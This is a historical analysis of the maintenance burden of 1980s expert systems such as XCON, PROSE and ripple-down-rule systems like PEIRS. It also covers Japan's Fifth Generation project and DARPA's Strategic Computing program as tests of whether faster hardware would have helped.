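Finding the rules that a change affects is difficult because rules interact only through working memory. One rule records how much panel space is free, and other rules, perhaps written by different people, use that fact later. These rules do not refer to one another. If the maintainer changes how the program records free space, any rule that relies on the old form may stop working, and it may never apply again without producing an error message. The maintainer has to search for every rule that reads the fact and work out when it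 does so.

Adding a condition to one rule can also accidentally change the order in which rules fire. Suppose a general rule puts the next board into any backplane with enough room, and a special rule checks panel space if the board is a multiplexer. The special rule matches all the facts that the general one does, plus one more, so it fires first. Then somebody adds a sensible condition to the general rule, that the regulator must have enough power left. Each rule now matches a fact that the other does not, so the engine no longer treats the multiplexer rule as the special case. It falls back on its other ways of choosing and may place the board before checking the panel. The person who added the power condition had no reason to look at the multiplexer rule.

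Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, identify this hidden control as one source of trouble in large rule bases. They call XCON's maintenance "a nightmare" and note that rules usually contain no statement of the job they perform, so a maintainer has to infer it from a rule's conditions and the changes it makes to working memory.

Maintenance was also harder because programmers could write the same thing in many ways. To make a panel check come first, a programmer can add a condition to the general rule, start a separate subtask, have another rule leave a marker in working memory, or rely on the special-case convention. Each works, but a maintainer used to one may not recognize another. The problem was already visible in 1980, when McDermott's group rewrote the 750-rule version in OPS5. The rewrite took four person-months, although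 a straight translation would have taken a few weeks. The new version had about 250 fewer rules, even with some added capabilities. About 150 of the dropped rules were redundant, were particular cases that a more general rule could cover, or belonged to needlessly complicated methods. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit makes a rule base convoluted, and he expected to need at least one more rewrite.

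In the same year he had written that refining and extending the knowledge of such a system was "quite easy". The early evidence supported him. To handle customers with special requirements, for instance, his group added about 100 rules that altered the facts in working memory at the right moment, after which the ordinary rules continued as usual. The ordinary rules themselves hardly changed. But someone who later read an ordinary rule could not tell from it that another rule might already have altered the facts it used. A technique that makes additions easy can therefore make later changes harder, and the early measurements covered mostly additions.

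Soloway and colleagues argue that the difficulty of updating a rule base does not grow in proportion to its size. Counting pairs of rules gives a rough idea of why. Among $n$ rules there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, and in the worst case a maintainer has to ask of any pair whether one rule interferes with the other. For 700 rules this is about 245,000 pairs, and for 6,200 rules it is about 19 million. The number of rules grew about ninefold and the number of pairs nearly eightyfold. Most pairs never interact, because their rules belong to different subtasks. If the rules come in sealed groups of 20, then 6,200 rules form 310 groups with 190 pairs each, or about 59,000 pairs in all, and doubling the rule base only doubles the number. Maintenance therefore depended heavily on how well the boundaries between groups held.

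### RIME

Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began using it to write a successor, XCON-in-RIME, that would be easier to maintain. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues at AT&T, explains that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the XCON team found ways to divide the rules into modules in which each maintainer could specialize.

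Yen and colleagues' own system, CLASP, illustrates how explicit structure can help. In CLASP, a rule's action only names an operation, such as displaying the status of a car. Separate pieces of code, called methods, perform the operation in different situations. The operation's definition also states whether to use the most specific method, for example, or all of them when several apply. For the multiplexer, the definition would state that the special method takes precedence. The choice would still depend on each method's conditions, but a maintainer would know where to find the policy. Yen and colleagues argue for these benefits with a simple example, which does not show how much labour the approach would save on thousands of rules.

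Soloway and colleagues assessed whether XCON-in-RIME would be easier to maintain than XCON, but Digital was still writing the new system in 1987, so they could judge only its potential. A real test would give both versions the same year's product changes and compare the hours maintainers spent and the errors they introduced. Wright and colleagues say that Digital had to develop special techniques to make maintenance easier and cheaper, but they do not quantify any improvement. The rule count kept rising, to more than 10,000 by 1989, but this does not show whether RIME succeeded, because a well-organized rule base can be larger and still easier to change.

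### PROSE: the same task without the tangle

AT&T's PROSE configured telephone equipment, and its builders designed it with XCON's maintenance problem in mind. The first product it handled was the DACS IV-2000, a digital switching system that filled up to nine tall frames and could cost more than a million dollars. Customers could order perhaps 100,000 or more configurations. Before PROSE, getting a specification to the factory generally took seven to fourteen days.

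The product knowledge in PROSE consists mainly of descriptions. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots, which signal boards and monitoring boards share. PROSE records that the shelf can hold from zero to seven of each, along with a formula that limits the signal boards to seven minus the number of monitoring boards. If an engineer asks for two monitoring boards, the program concludes that at most five signal boards will fit, and it reports a contradiction if the engineer then asks for six. The knowledge base does not specify when to check this, because its language, C-Classic, works out the consequences whenever someone adds a fact. C-Classic also compares the descriptions with one another when the program loads them, so it catches many mistakes before anyone runs an order. Wright and colleagues compare this to a programming language that rejects a program if it uses a number where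 a word should be.

PROSE used the same knowledge base for three groups: sales consultants preparing quotes, engineers designing systems, and clerks checking orders that customers had drawn up themselves. When AT&T made major changes to the DACS IV-2000 soon after the first release, the team updated all three versions of the program by changing only the knowledge base.

The first release took a team of seven people eight months from first contact with its customers in January 1990, although they started from an existing version of C-Classic. Wright and colleagues write that later products took a fraction of that time. They give less evidence on upkeep. They report that changes became easier to make but give no hours per change, and they list the financial benefits as expectations. They were also describing their own system. PROSE had a simpler job than XCON in some respects, and for the DACS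 IV-2000 the knowledge base was only 15 percent of the code. The rest was conventional programming, much of it reusable for other products.

The comparison still helps to separate two kinds of maintenance cost. If a program has $N$ rules, a fraction $f$ of them change each year, and each change takes $h$ hours, then the yearly labour is

$$L = N f h$$

A better language reduces $h$ and may also reduce $N$, as the move to OPS5 did. It has much less effect on $f$, which depends largely on the products. Wright and colleagues found that the rate of change for some AT&T products approached the 40 to 50 percent a year that Digital had estimated for XCON.

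### What the upkeep bought

The lecture notes put XCON's savings at $25 million a year by 1986, and other accounts give $40 million a year for about the same time. Part of the gap may come from scope, because Digital was using several rule-based configuration programs by the end of the decade, and an estimate for all of them would be higher than one for XCON alone. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by members of Digital's team, treats them together as a core of configuration systems. Some accounts may also subtract the cost of running the systems while others don't. Neither figure is audited. The savings came from giving away fewer free parts to make up for errors, from faster assembly and from better customer satisfaction, the last of which is hard to value in dollars.

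A rough check suggests that $25 million is at least possible. The program processed 80,000 orders in about six and a half years, or about 12,000 a year. At that rate, the savings would be about $2,000 an order, or less if 1986 was busier than average.

Maintenance probably cost much less than the savings. If each of the 3,100 yearly changes took a full day, including testing, and an engineer cost $100,000 a year with overheads, the changes would take about 14 people and cost $1.4 million a year. If each took a week, they would take about 70 people and cost $7 million, which is still less than a third of the lower estimate of savings. Component data, user support and new features would add to this. Maintenance took a lot of labour but did not make XCON a bad investment, as Bobrow and colleagues had also concluded.

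Digital was also short of trained maintainers. When it adopted XSEL, a companion program that helped salespeople choose components, the people who maintained XCON had no time to look after a second system, so Digital had to train more. It set up a training program that took about a year, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Groups inside the company also competed for the few AI researchers it could hire. Polit called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system that nobody updates quickly becomes obsolete.

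Digital stopped using XCON in the early 1990s, according to later accounts, which give no reason. Maintenance may not have been the reason, since the company had paid for a decade of changes and the program kept growing for years after the warnings of 1987.

### Would a faster computer have cut the labour?

Speed was a problem for XCON. At the end of 1979, an order took about two and a half minutes of processor time on one of Digital's large PDP-10 computers. The time rose to five minutes because orders became more complicated and the plants asked for the second pass. It then tripled to 15 minutes when Digital moved the program to a VAX in August 1980. Digital wanted less than two minutes. The remedy was mostly better software. Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS, rewrote the inference engine in a lower-level language, and early timings suggested that an average order would take about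 a minute and a half on the same VAX.

A tenfold speedup of this kind helps maintainers as well as users. Rerunning 50 old orders after a change takes twelve and a half hours at 15 minutes each, but an hour and a quarter at a minute and a half. People still have to read the results, however. In the 1979 test, the experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48, or about 58 hours in total. The program needed about two hours of processor time, so a faster computer could have saved no more than that.

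More computing power could also have saved labour by letting search replace some of the rules that caused XCON's ordering problems. XCON needed knowledge of which parts fit together, and also of what to do next, so that it would never have to backtrack. A program on a fast enough machine can try many arrangements and keep the best, so it needs less knowledge of what to do next. PROSE did this for price quotes. Given the signal capacity a customer wanted, it looked for a solution with one frame of equipment, then with two, and so on, and returned all the solutions of the smallest size that worked. Nobody had to write rules about which frame to choose first. But a search program for XCON's task would still have needed the constraint that a nine-slot backplane cannot straddle two regulators, and someone would still have had to update it when a new box had three regulators.

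It is harder to say how many of the changes came from the product line. Wright and colleagues attribute the pace of change to the market and say that developers had no control over it. The similar rates at Digital and AT&T, in programs with very different designs, suggest that products caused much of the change. But the two rates are not independent, because AT&T's team knew Digital's figure and described their own only as approaching it. Sources also report Digital's figure differently. Soloway and colleagues put it at half the rules, while Wright and colleagues, citing Bachant, put it at 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge. If both are right, most of the rule changes could have followed from new or altered products, but the two numbers may be the same estimate in different words.

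The best breakdown of why rules were added is from 1980, when XCON was still new. Between June and December it gained about 350 rules. About 100 filled gaps exposed by problem reports. The other 250 added features people had asked for: the second pass for incomplete orders, the handling of special customer requirements, and the floor plan. By 1987 the mix was probably different, since XCON covered many more machines and its early gaps had closed.

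Any program for this task would have needed updating as Digital's products changed. A conventional program would have needed new code for each new component. A program that learned from past orders would have had no examples of newly announced machines, so engineers would have had to describe the new parts to it in some other form.

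## What became of other rule-based systems: business surveys and a pathology laboratory

XCON was an unusual expert system, with a permanent staff and a product line that changed quickly. A rule base for a business with more stable products might have needed much less work, while one without a staff might have decayed within a year or two, so XCON alone is weak evidence of how other systems fared.

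### Five years after the catalogue

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up the first wave of commercial expert systems, built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the losses came at a steady rate, about a fifth of the surviving systems disappeared each year.

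The survival rate for all expert systems may have been lower than one third, because a catalogue of applications probably leaves out many projects that never reached regular use. But companies also drop ordinary programs, so the figure would be more informative alongside the survival rate of conventional business software of the same age.

Gill found that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they missed their technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities shifted.

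This seems to be evidence against blaming the maintenance burden, since a rule base that cost too much to update should have missed its economic objectives. But losing developers and failing to hand a system over to maintainers are both problems of upkeep. Suppose one knowledge engineer writes 300 rules for the bakery and then leaves. Her successor does not know which rules are special cases of others, or which ones she added to work around a fault elsewhere. The bakery stops updating the program, and a year later the bakers stop trusting it. A manager could fairly call this a staffing problem, but her departure would have done less harm if a newcomer could have understood the rules quickly. Gill's categories don't separate staffing problems from the difficulty of maintaining rules, and the loss of a programmer can cripple a conventional program too.

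Many companies faced this risk. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes an earlier study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. That study found no evidence that managerial support made a system more successful, though other studies of the time did find it important. Gill's emphasis on management is therefore plausible but not settled, and "management" covers many different things.

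### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and his co-authors helped to develop eight applications at Nokia's research centre between 1986 and 1990 and looked back at them more than a decade later. They chose systems that had been in industrial use for a long time, so their cases don't show how often expert systems survived. The cases are useful because the authors knew why each system had prospered or stopped.

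One of the eight, MATIAS, assessed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. Most of its knowledge was already in documents about loan policy, so the knowledge engineers had less to extract from experts than MYCIN's builders did. They still needed a few thousand rules to represent the documents, and a rule base that large was hard to check and maintain. The bank kept using MATIAS anyway. RFT, which helped engineers design radio circuits, was less successful. Its builders collected design rules from experienced engineers and built a prototype fairly easily, but updating the rules became a problem, and the rules never reached a wide group of users. RFT's graphical interface was its most successful part, and engineers were still using it in 2002.

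Other systems at Nokia ended for reasons unrelated to rules. DXCON configured telephone exchanges, a job like XCON's, and handled several hundred deliveries before the company's fixed-exchange business shrank. It was also slow, with some operations taking about half an hour even after several rounds of optimization. Nurminen and colleagues attribute this mainly to a large and complicated database. A faster computer would have shortened these delays, but would not have made RFT easier to maintain.

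### Counting successes

The most favourable evidence comes from counts of systems in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems, 97 percent of which had appeared since 1986. It describes expert systems as indispensable tools and reports many cases in which they cut a task from days to hours or minutes.

These records show that expert systems could be useful in many kinds of business, but not how long the systems lasted. Companies and developers rarely publish articles about failures and usually write about a success while it is new. A system that went into use in 1988, appeared in a journal in 1989 and went out of use in 1991 could be among the 440. If the systems in the survey disappeared as fast as those in Gill's catalogue, about 150 would have lasted five years.

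The published cases were also a small minority. Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter article *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that there were several hundred working systems of medium or large size and several thousand smaller ones for modest jobs such as troubleshooting equipment. The newsletter's staff got their figures from vendors and users, and described their method as less than scientific. They expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990. More than half of Gill's five-year period had already passed, and he later wrote that a market once forecast at $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

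### Small systems in British companies

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found in *Expert systems in UK business* that expert systems were fairly easy to maintain. They updated a 1984 report by talking to staff at 15 organisations, including British Gas, Shell and Unilever. They called maintaining the knowledge bases a serious responsibility but "far less onerous" than maintaining large programs in COBOL, the usual language for business software.

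The two consultants compared small expert systems with large conventional programs. Project teams averaged two or three people, and a typical system took between three person-months and two person-years to build. Small programs are generally easier to maintain, so the comparison is weak evidence that expert systems are. The consultants had also chosen organisations likely to have interesting experience, left out all the banks, and reported impressions because companies would not release figures. They did not claim that the sample was representative.

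One of their project reports gives figures for a program that British Telecom built to find faults in office telephones. An experienced repairer spent less than ten days on it, including seven interviews, and a knowledge engineer who had never built an expert system spent 14 weeks. The finished program had 270 rules, or nearly four for each working day. That supports the common estimate of a few rules a day, at least for a small system in a well-understood subject. The program went into use at three repair centres, where it found some faults that nobody had explicitly entered.

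D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also explain why British companies reported less trouble than researchers did in getting knowledge from experts. When the expertise was hard to put into words, companies chose one of the many easier projects instead. The experts who did take part were articulate and seldom tired of talking about their skills. Companies therefore avoided the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by choosing easier projects, and a survey of finished systems could not include the harder ones they had passed over.

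D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins agree with Gill about why projects ended. Each project depended on a local manager, whom they call its "father", and was liable to decline when he moved to another job. The participants named such transfers as the main reason some large developments failed.

The surveys therefore suggest that XCON was unusual mainly in its size and staffing. Most expert systems were small, could be maintained while somebody took an interest, and often fell out of use when that person left. Larger rule bases such as MATIAS ran into the same kind of trouble as XCON. The best evidence on whether that trouble was avoidable comes from a hospital in Sydney.

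### Why GARVAN-ES1 kept growing

GARVAN-ES1 interpreted blood tests for thyroid disease at Sydney's Garvan Institute of Medical Research. The institute used it routinely from 1984, for about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its builders kept developing it, correcting rules as errors came up, and it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. By then it was hard to maintain, and adding rules was slow, at about two a day.

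The case is a useful comparison with XCON because thyroid disease, unlike a computer product line, changes little from year to year. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a report by Paul Compton, one of the system's builders, that it always needed one more essential change. Menzies concludes that a record of expert knowledge may never reach a final form even when the subject itself is stable. Part of the maintenance burden therefore came from writing the knowledge down rather than from changes in the subject.

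Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blame a misunderstanding of what experts do when they explain themselves. In their view, experts never report how they reached a decision. They justify it, and the justification depends on what they are arguing against. Suppose a colleague thinks that hot water spoiled a loaf. The baker answers that the yeast was stale because the packet was out of date. If the colleague had suspected rye flour, the baker would have pointed out that the loaf was white. Each answer suits its conversation, but a knowledge engineer who turns the first into a general rule, that an expired packet means stale yeast, will misdiagnose rye loaves and have to go back for another condition, and then another.

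### Adding exceptions

Compton and Jansen's remedy was ripple-down rules, a way of organising a rule base so that each correction applies only in the context that prompted it. When the program gives a wrong answer, the expert adds an exception to the rule that gave it, without editing the rule itself, and the program stores the case that led to the exception.

Take three dense loaves from the bakery:

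| | Loaf A | Loaf B | Loaf C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in an hour | a fifth | a third | a tenth |
| Crumb | dense | dense | dense |
| Packet | 30 days past date | 7 days past date | 2 days past date |
| Flour | white | rye | white |
| Water | 40 °C | 40 °C | 60 °C |
| Baker's diagnosis | stale yeast | normal for rye | hot water killed the yeast |

The program starts with a default answer, "no fault found". Loaf A gets that answer, the baker disagrees, and she adds rule 1:

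- Rule 1: IF the dough grew by less than half in an hour AND the crumb is dense AND the packet is past its date, THEN the yeast was stale.

Loaf B also satisfies rule 1, so the program wrongly blames the yeast. It now displays loaf B beside loaf A, the case stored with rule 1, and marks the differences, which are the growth, the age of the packet and the flour. The baker chooses the flour and attaches an exception to rule 1:

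- Rule 2: EXCEPT IF the flour is rye, THEN the loaf is normal for rye.

The program tests rule 2 only when rule 1 applies, and loaf A keeps its diagnosis because its flour is white. When loaf C arrives, rule 1 applies, rule 2 does not, and the program again blames the yeast. The baker compares loaf C with loaf A and adds another exception, which the program tries when rule 2 fails:

- Rule 3: EXCEPT IF the water was above 50 °C, THEN hot water killed the yeast.

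This time she did not have to think about loaf B, because a rye loaf never reaches rule 3. The program follows a single path of rules for each loaf and takes its answer from the last rule on that path that applied. A new rule can therefore change the answers only for cases that used to end at one particular rule, so the expert has to check only those. In an ordinary rule base of several thousand rules, a maintainer who adds one may have to consider any of the others.

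The earlier attempt to fix the bakery program made rule 1 require wheat flour, which left the old records without a diagnosis. With ripple-down rules, those records keep their old diagnoses because rule 2 applies only if somebody has recorded rye.

Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* gives a real example from thyroid testing. One patient received diagnosis 11 instead of the correct 15. Her record differed from the stored case in three entries, and the expert chose one of them, that she was sick, as the condition for the exception.

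The method guarantees that the new rule fits the stored cases, but the expert can still choose a bad condition. If the baker had made the exception for packets less than ten days out of date, it would have fitted loaves A and B equally well, but the program would have classified loaf C, a white loaf, as normal for rye. She may also have to enter the same knowledge twice. A rye loaf made with water at 60 °C stops at rule 2, so it needs its own exception about hot water. The comparison covers only recorded properties, so if the table had no row for flour, the baker would have had to add one. Gaines and Compton count being able to add properties as an advantage over learning programs, which can use only the properties already in the database.

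The Garvan group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, replacing its 650 complicated rules with about 550 simpler ones. People could develop ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. At the new rate, one person could enter all 550 in 55 hours instead of 275 working days. Some of the gain probably came from doing the job a second time, with years of past cases to draw on and the diagnoses already worked out.

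### PEIRS at St Vincent's Hospital

PEIRS was a better test because it was built this way from the beginning. It wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. The hospital's earlier software could only attach generic remarks, such as when a result was outside the normal range, and a pathologist had to choose or write anything more specific. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, which describes every routine use its authors knew of, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. A pathologist checked its comments.

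One doctor, a trainee specialist in chemical pathology, built the rules. The system had about 200 rules when it went into use and about 2,000 by the end, which is roughly 450 new rules a year, or two each working day. XCON's 1979 prototype grew faster, but its builders worked on it full time. *Ripple down rules*, an article on the method, describes building a system like PEIRS as a minor daily task for the expert, who corrects wrong interpretations as they turn up.

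PEIRS worked and took little effort to maintain, but it went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases and receive its comments. This fits Gill's findings well, because the cause was a change elsewhere in the organisation.

Members of the PEIRS team and others then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells software based on the method, mainly to medical laboratories. Over 90 sites have used it, and the laboratories' own staff have built more than 800 knowledge bases after a few days of training. The largest has about 16,000 rules, well over XCON's final count. The company's version of the method can give several independent conclusions for one case, whereas the version in PEIRS gave only one.

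The median time for a pathologist to add a rule is a minute or two. This is supported by the record of one knowledge base, which reached 3,000 rules over eight years. People spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule.

These figures appear in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, which relies partly on the company's own documents and notes that Compton holds a small stake in it. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *About RippleDown* contrasts one minute per rule with an "industry average of 2-5 rules per day" but cites no source for that average. The two numbers also cover different work. The daily rate includes interviews, programming and testing, as in the British Telecom project, while the minute excludes the time a pathologist spends reading reports, noticing a wrong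 comment and identifying which feature of the results makes it wrong.

This is still a fair way to count for a laboratory, since pathologists had to read many of the reports anyway. The method uses an expert's ordinary work and adds very little to it. It therefore saves work compared with the knowledge engineer's interviews, even if the true ratio is well below the one implied by the company's figures, between about 100 and 240 for an eight-hour day.

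### What the method did not fix

Ripple-down rules do little to reduce brittleness. A loaf that fits none of the rules gets the default answer, and an unusual loaf that satisfies rule 1 gets a diagnosis of stale yeast, both without a warning. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* points out that even a fairly complete system makes stupid errors within its own subject. There are far too many possible combinations of test results to go through with an expert, and experts' answers become speculative when a combination is outside their experience.

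The method depends instead on somebody catching the error. At St Vincent's a pathologist checked the comments. Across Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers, more than 80 percent of patient-specific reports now go out without human validation, and users decide how much checking each kind of comment needs. Presumably they check comments less once those have proved reliable, so a person is least likely to see a rare case that falls under a trusted rule.

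Hand-written rules were sometimes less brittle than methods trained on data. A 2010 IBM Research study compared several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses, including hand-written ripple-down rules, a decision tree and a statistical learning method. They all performed similarly on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data. On addresses from across India, the rules did much better than the other methods, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

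### Rules, or the way people organised them

Ripple-down rules cut the time per change from hours to minutes. The number of changes stayed about the same, since pathologists kept finding mistakes and adding rules for years. So for work like thyroid testing, most of the maintenance labour came from the way people had organised their rules. In 1975, any programmer could have stored past cases and attached exceptions to rules, and checking against a stored case would have taken almost no computing power.

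XCON's work was harder to organise this way. A pathology report has one set of results and receives comments, which do not alter the data that later rules use. XCON built a configuration step by step, and each step changed the space and power left for later ones. An exception that moved one board could spoil the placement of another, so the maintainer could not check only one rule's past cases. Erudine, a company that used ripple-down rules to replace old business software, may have met this difficulty. Some of the programs it was replacing produced very complicated outputs, and analysts had to do a lot of work to construct these before they could write any rules. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* offers this only as speculation, and reports that the company failed because large customers did not pay their bills.

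It is also unclear how many of the systems in Gill's survey the method could have saved. It might have helped those that lost their developers, because a doctor with a few days' training can take over a ripple-down rule base. It would not have helped where users disliked a system or corporate priorities changed, and PEIRS itself went out of use when the hospital replaced its computers. The method also spread slowly. According to the appendix, in all but one of the known industrial applications, the person promoting ripple-down rules had worked with them before.

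The Sydney work partly supports the skeptics in the dispute over computing power, because the labour fell without help from faster machines. People who had spent years struggling with GARVAN-ES1 found a better way of writing programs. But the work also weakens the skeptics' case, because they often treat high upkeep as an unavoidable part of entering knowledge by hand, and in laboratories a fairly simple idea could remove it.

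## Faster machines for rules: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing program

The Japanese and American governments took a different approach from the Sydney group by funding machines meant to run rules hundreds or thousands of times faster. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1992, and the US Strategic Computing program ran from 1983 to 1993. These programs are the closest thing to a direct test of whether slow computers were holding back rule-based AI.

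### What a faster engine can do

The Japanese project measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A logical inference is one step of backward chaining, in which the engine takes a goal, finds a rule or recorded fact that matches it, and replaces the goal with the rule's conditions, if any. Suppose the bakery's engine has to show that hot water killed the yeast, and the baker has already recorded the measurements. The engine matches the goal to rule 2, which requires failed yeast and hot water. It matches "the yeast failed" to rule 1, which requires slow growth and a dense crumb. Then it looks up the growth, the crumb and the water temperature. A workstation of the early 1980s, which managed up to about 100,000 LIPS, could make these five inferences in 50 millionths of a second.

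The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran Strategic Computing, measured speed in rules fired per second. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the program, defines a firing as examining a rule, interpreting it and responding to it in a particular situation. This could take tens of thousands of machine instructions on existing systems, while a logical inference took perhaps a few hundred, so the two programs' speeds are not directly comparable.

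A baker would not notice a faster engine. Speed matters when the engine has to try many combinations, and even then it buys less than one might expect. If there are $b$ ways to continue at each step and the engine tries them all, a machine $s$ times faster can look further ahead by only

$$\frac{\log s}{\log b}$$

steps. For XCON, with its three or so options at each step, a thousandfold faster computer would have let a blind search look only about six steps further. A rule that picks the right option removes the need to search at that step altogether, which is one reason Feigenbaum thought knowledge mattered more than inference. Six more steps can still be worth a lot in a game such as chess.

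### Japan's parallel inference machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project through a new institute, ICOT, which it set up with the country's computer makers. The project cost roughly 54 billion yen, or about $300 million to $430 million depending on the exchange rate. Its engineers wanted a computer designed around logic instead of arithmetic. Programmers would write facts and rules in a language descended from Prolog, whose basic operation is logical inference, and many processors would work on them at once.

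The hardware target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), at least a thousand times the speed of a workstation. The early plans also set knowledge and language goals, including speech understanding, knowledge bases with tens of thousands of rules, and machine translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy. Engineers could pursue the speed target by adding processors. But a translation program needs knowledge to tell whether "bank" means a riverside or a lender, and somebody has to find a way to supply that knowledge however many processors the program runs on.

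ICOT and its partners built five parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors. The bigger machines had peak speeds between 100 million and a few hundred million LIPS, reaching the lower end of the target but not the upper end. Such peaks come from short, simple test programs, so applications ran more slowly.

The faster machines also needed a less convenient programming language. When a rule fails in Prolog, the system goes back and tries another. This is awkward with hundreds of processors, because when one of them abandons a choice, others may already have built on it. KL1, the language of the parallel machines, therefore does not go back. When several rules might apply, it runs a short test on each, commits to one that passes, and drops the rest for good. If a bakery program in KL1 committed to hot water and that diagnosis failed, it would never try stale yeast unless the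 programmer had written code to explore both. The programmer had to manage the search, and the rules became less like a plain statement of what a baker knows.

Some applications made good use of the machines. MGTP, a theorem prover, settled several open questions in finite algebra, which required little knowledge but a lot of search. HELIC-II reasoned about criminal cases from statutes and past judgments, but people first had to write these out in logical form, so it faced the same bottleneck as MYCIN. Nothing ICOT built could translate or converse as its planners had first hoped, and the project had concentrated increasingly on the machines and their programming language.

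The machines also failed commercially. Ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that a standard workstation soon offered much of the same benefit at a far lower price, with software that customers already used. This explains why the machines didn't sell, but not why the project missed its language goals. Defenders of the project regard it as research ahead of its time, and point to its parallel programming methods and the people it trained. They can also fairly say that it largely met its speed target. Meeting that target makes the project better evidence about the value of speed, because the machines were fast and still lacked the necessary knowledge.

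### DARPA's plan

DARPA opened its case for Strategic Computing with the example of a radar that could track an aircraft through its manoeuvres. In a recent conflict, the enemy, who owned the same model, sent four aircraft in a tight group that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers took several days to recreate the situation at home, write a fix, and fly the new software out. DARPA expected expert systems to adapt much faster, because users could change a knowledge base quickly.

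The radar failed because it was brittle, and an expert system whose builders had not foreseen the trick would have failed too. DARPA was offering a faster way to repair such failures, but somebody in the field would still have had to notice the problem, understand it and write a correct rule under fire. Most of Digital's trouble with maintaining XCON came after 1983.

The plan centred on three military applications: a reconnaissance vehicle that would drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help a naval commander manage a battle. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the planners set many of the program's benchmarks with these applications in mind. The estimates for their expert systems were:

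| System | Rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 rules a second |
| Autonomous vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 rules a second |
| Pilot's associate, for basic monitoring of the aircraft alone | several thousand | perhaps 100 times current speeds |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |
| Goal for the technology as a whole | 30,000 | 12,000 rules a second, at up to five times real time |

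The last line would let a commander run a simulated battle five times faster than a real one. DARPA warned that its rules-per-second figures were only for comparison, because later rules would be more complex than those of 1983.

These estimates suggest that the vehicle needed faster computers more for vision than for rules. If a firing took 20,000 instructions, then 7,000 firings a second would need 140 million instructions a second, about four times what the most powerful conventional computers delivered. DARPA estimated that vision would need 10 to 100 billion, roughly 70 to 700 times as much. Existing hardware was too slow for vision, and one experimental robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. The shortage was worse in a vehicle, because the computers had to weigh less than a few hundred pounds and use under a kilowatt of power.

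### Writing 30,000 rules

DARPA knew that speed was not the only problem. Its plan describes getting knowledge out of experts and into a usable form as the most time-consuming part of building an expert system, and emphasizes that work heavily. DARPA hoped for tools that would take in knowledge automatically from experts, text and data.

Without such tools, writing the rules would have taken a great deal of labour. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a program history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, report that MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. They would take about 240 at PUFF's rate of half a rule a day, and about 40 at XCON's first-year rate of three rules a day.

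Even 240 person-years would have cost only about $24 million at $100,000 a year each, and DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The program could have paid for the typing, interviewing and testing, but experts with time to spare and trained builders were harder to find. DARPA's yearly AI budget roughly tripled, from $14 million to $44 million, and Roland and Shiman quote an observer's worry that the manager in charge might have more money than scientists. These figures leave out upkeep. If half the rules changed each year, as they did at Digital, a system of 30,000 rules would have needed 15,000 rule changes a year.

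### The search for a general-purpose expert system

DARPA hoped to save labour by funding ready-made expert systems that builders could load with knowledge of any field, such as tanks or aircraft. It gave the main contracts to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young Californian companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found. IntelliCorp promised software that would help to acquire knowledge, reason about hypothetical situations, plan, and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these separately, but nobody had combined them in one program. Other contractors studied knowledge acquisition, explanation and reasoning with uncertain facts.

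Both companies had trouble integrating the components of their systems. Teknowledge's system, ABE, was late and did not meet its specification. It was written in LISP, a language popular with AI researchers, but General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted its expert systems in the more common language C. DARPA would not pay for the conversion. IntelliCorp produced a demonstration system and put parts of it into its commercial product, KEE. After its research leader left in 1987, his team kept improving separate parts without making them work together.

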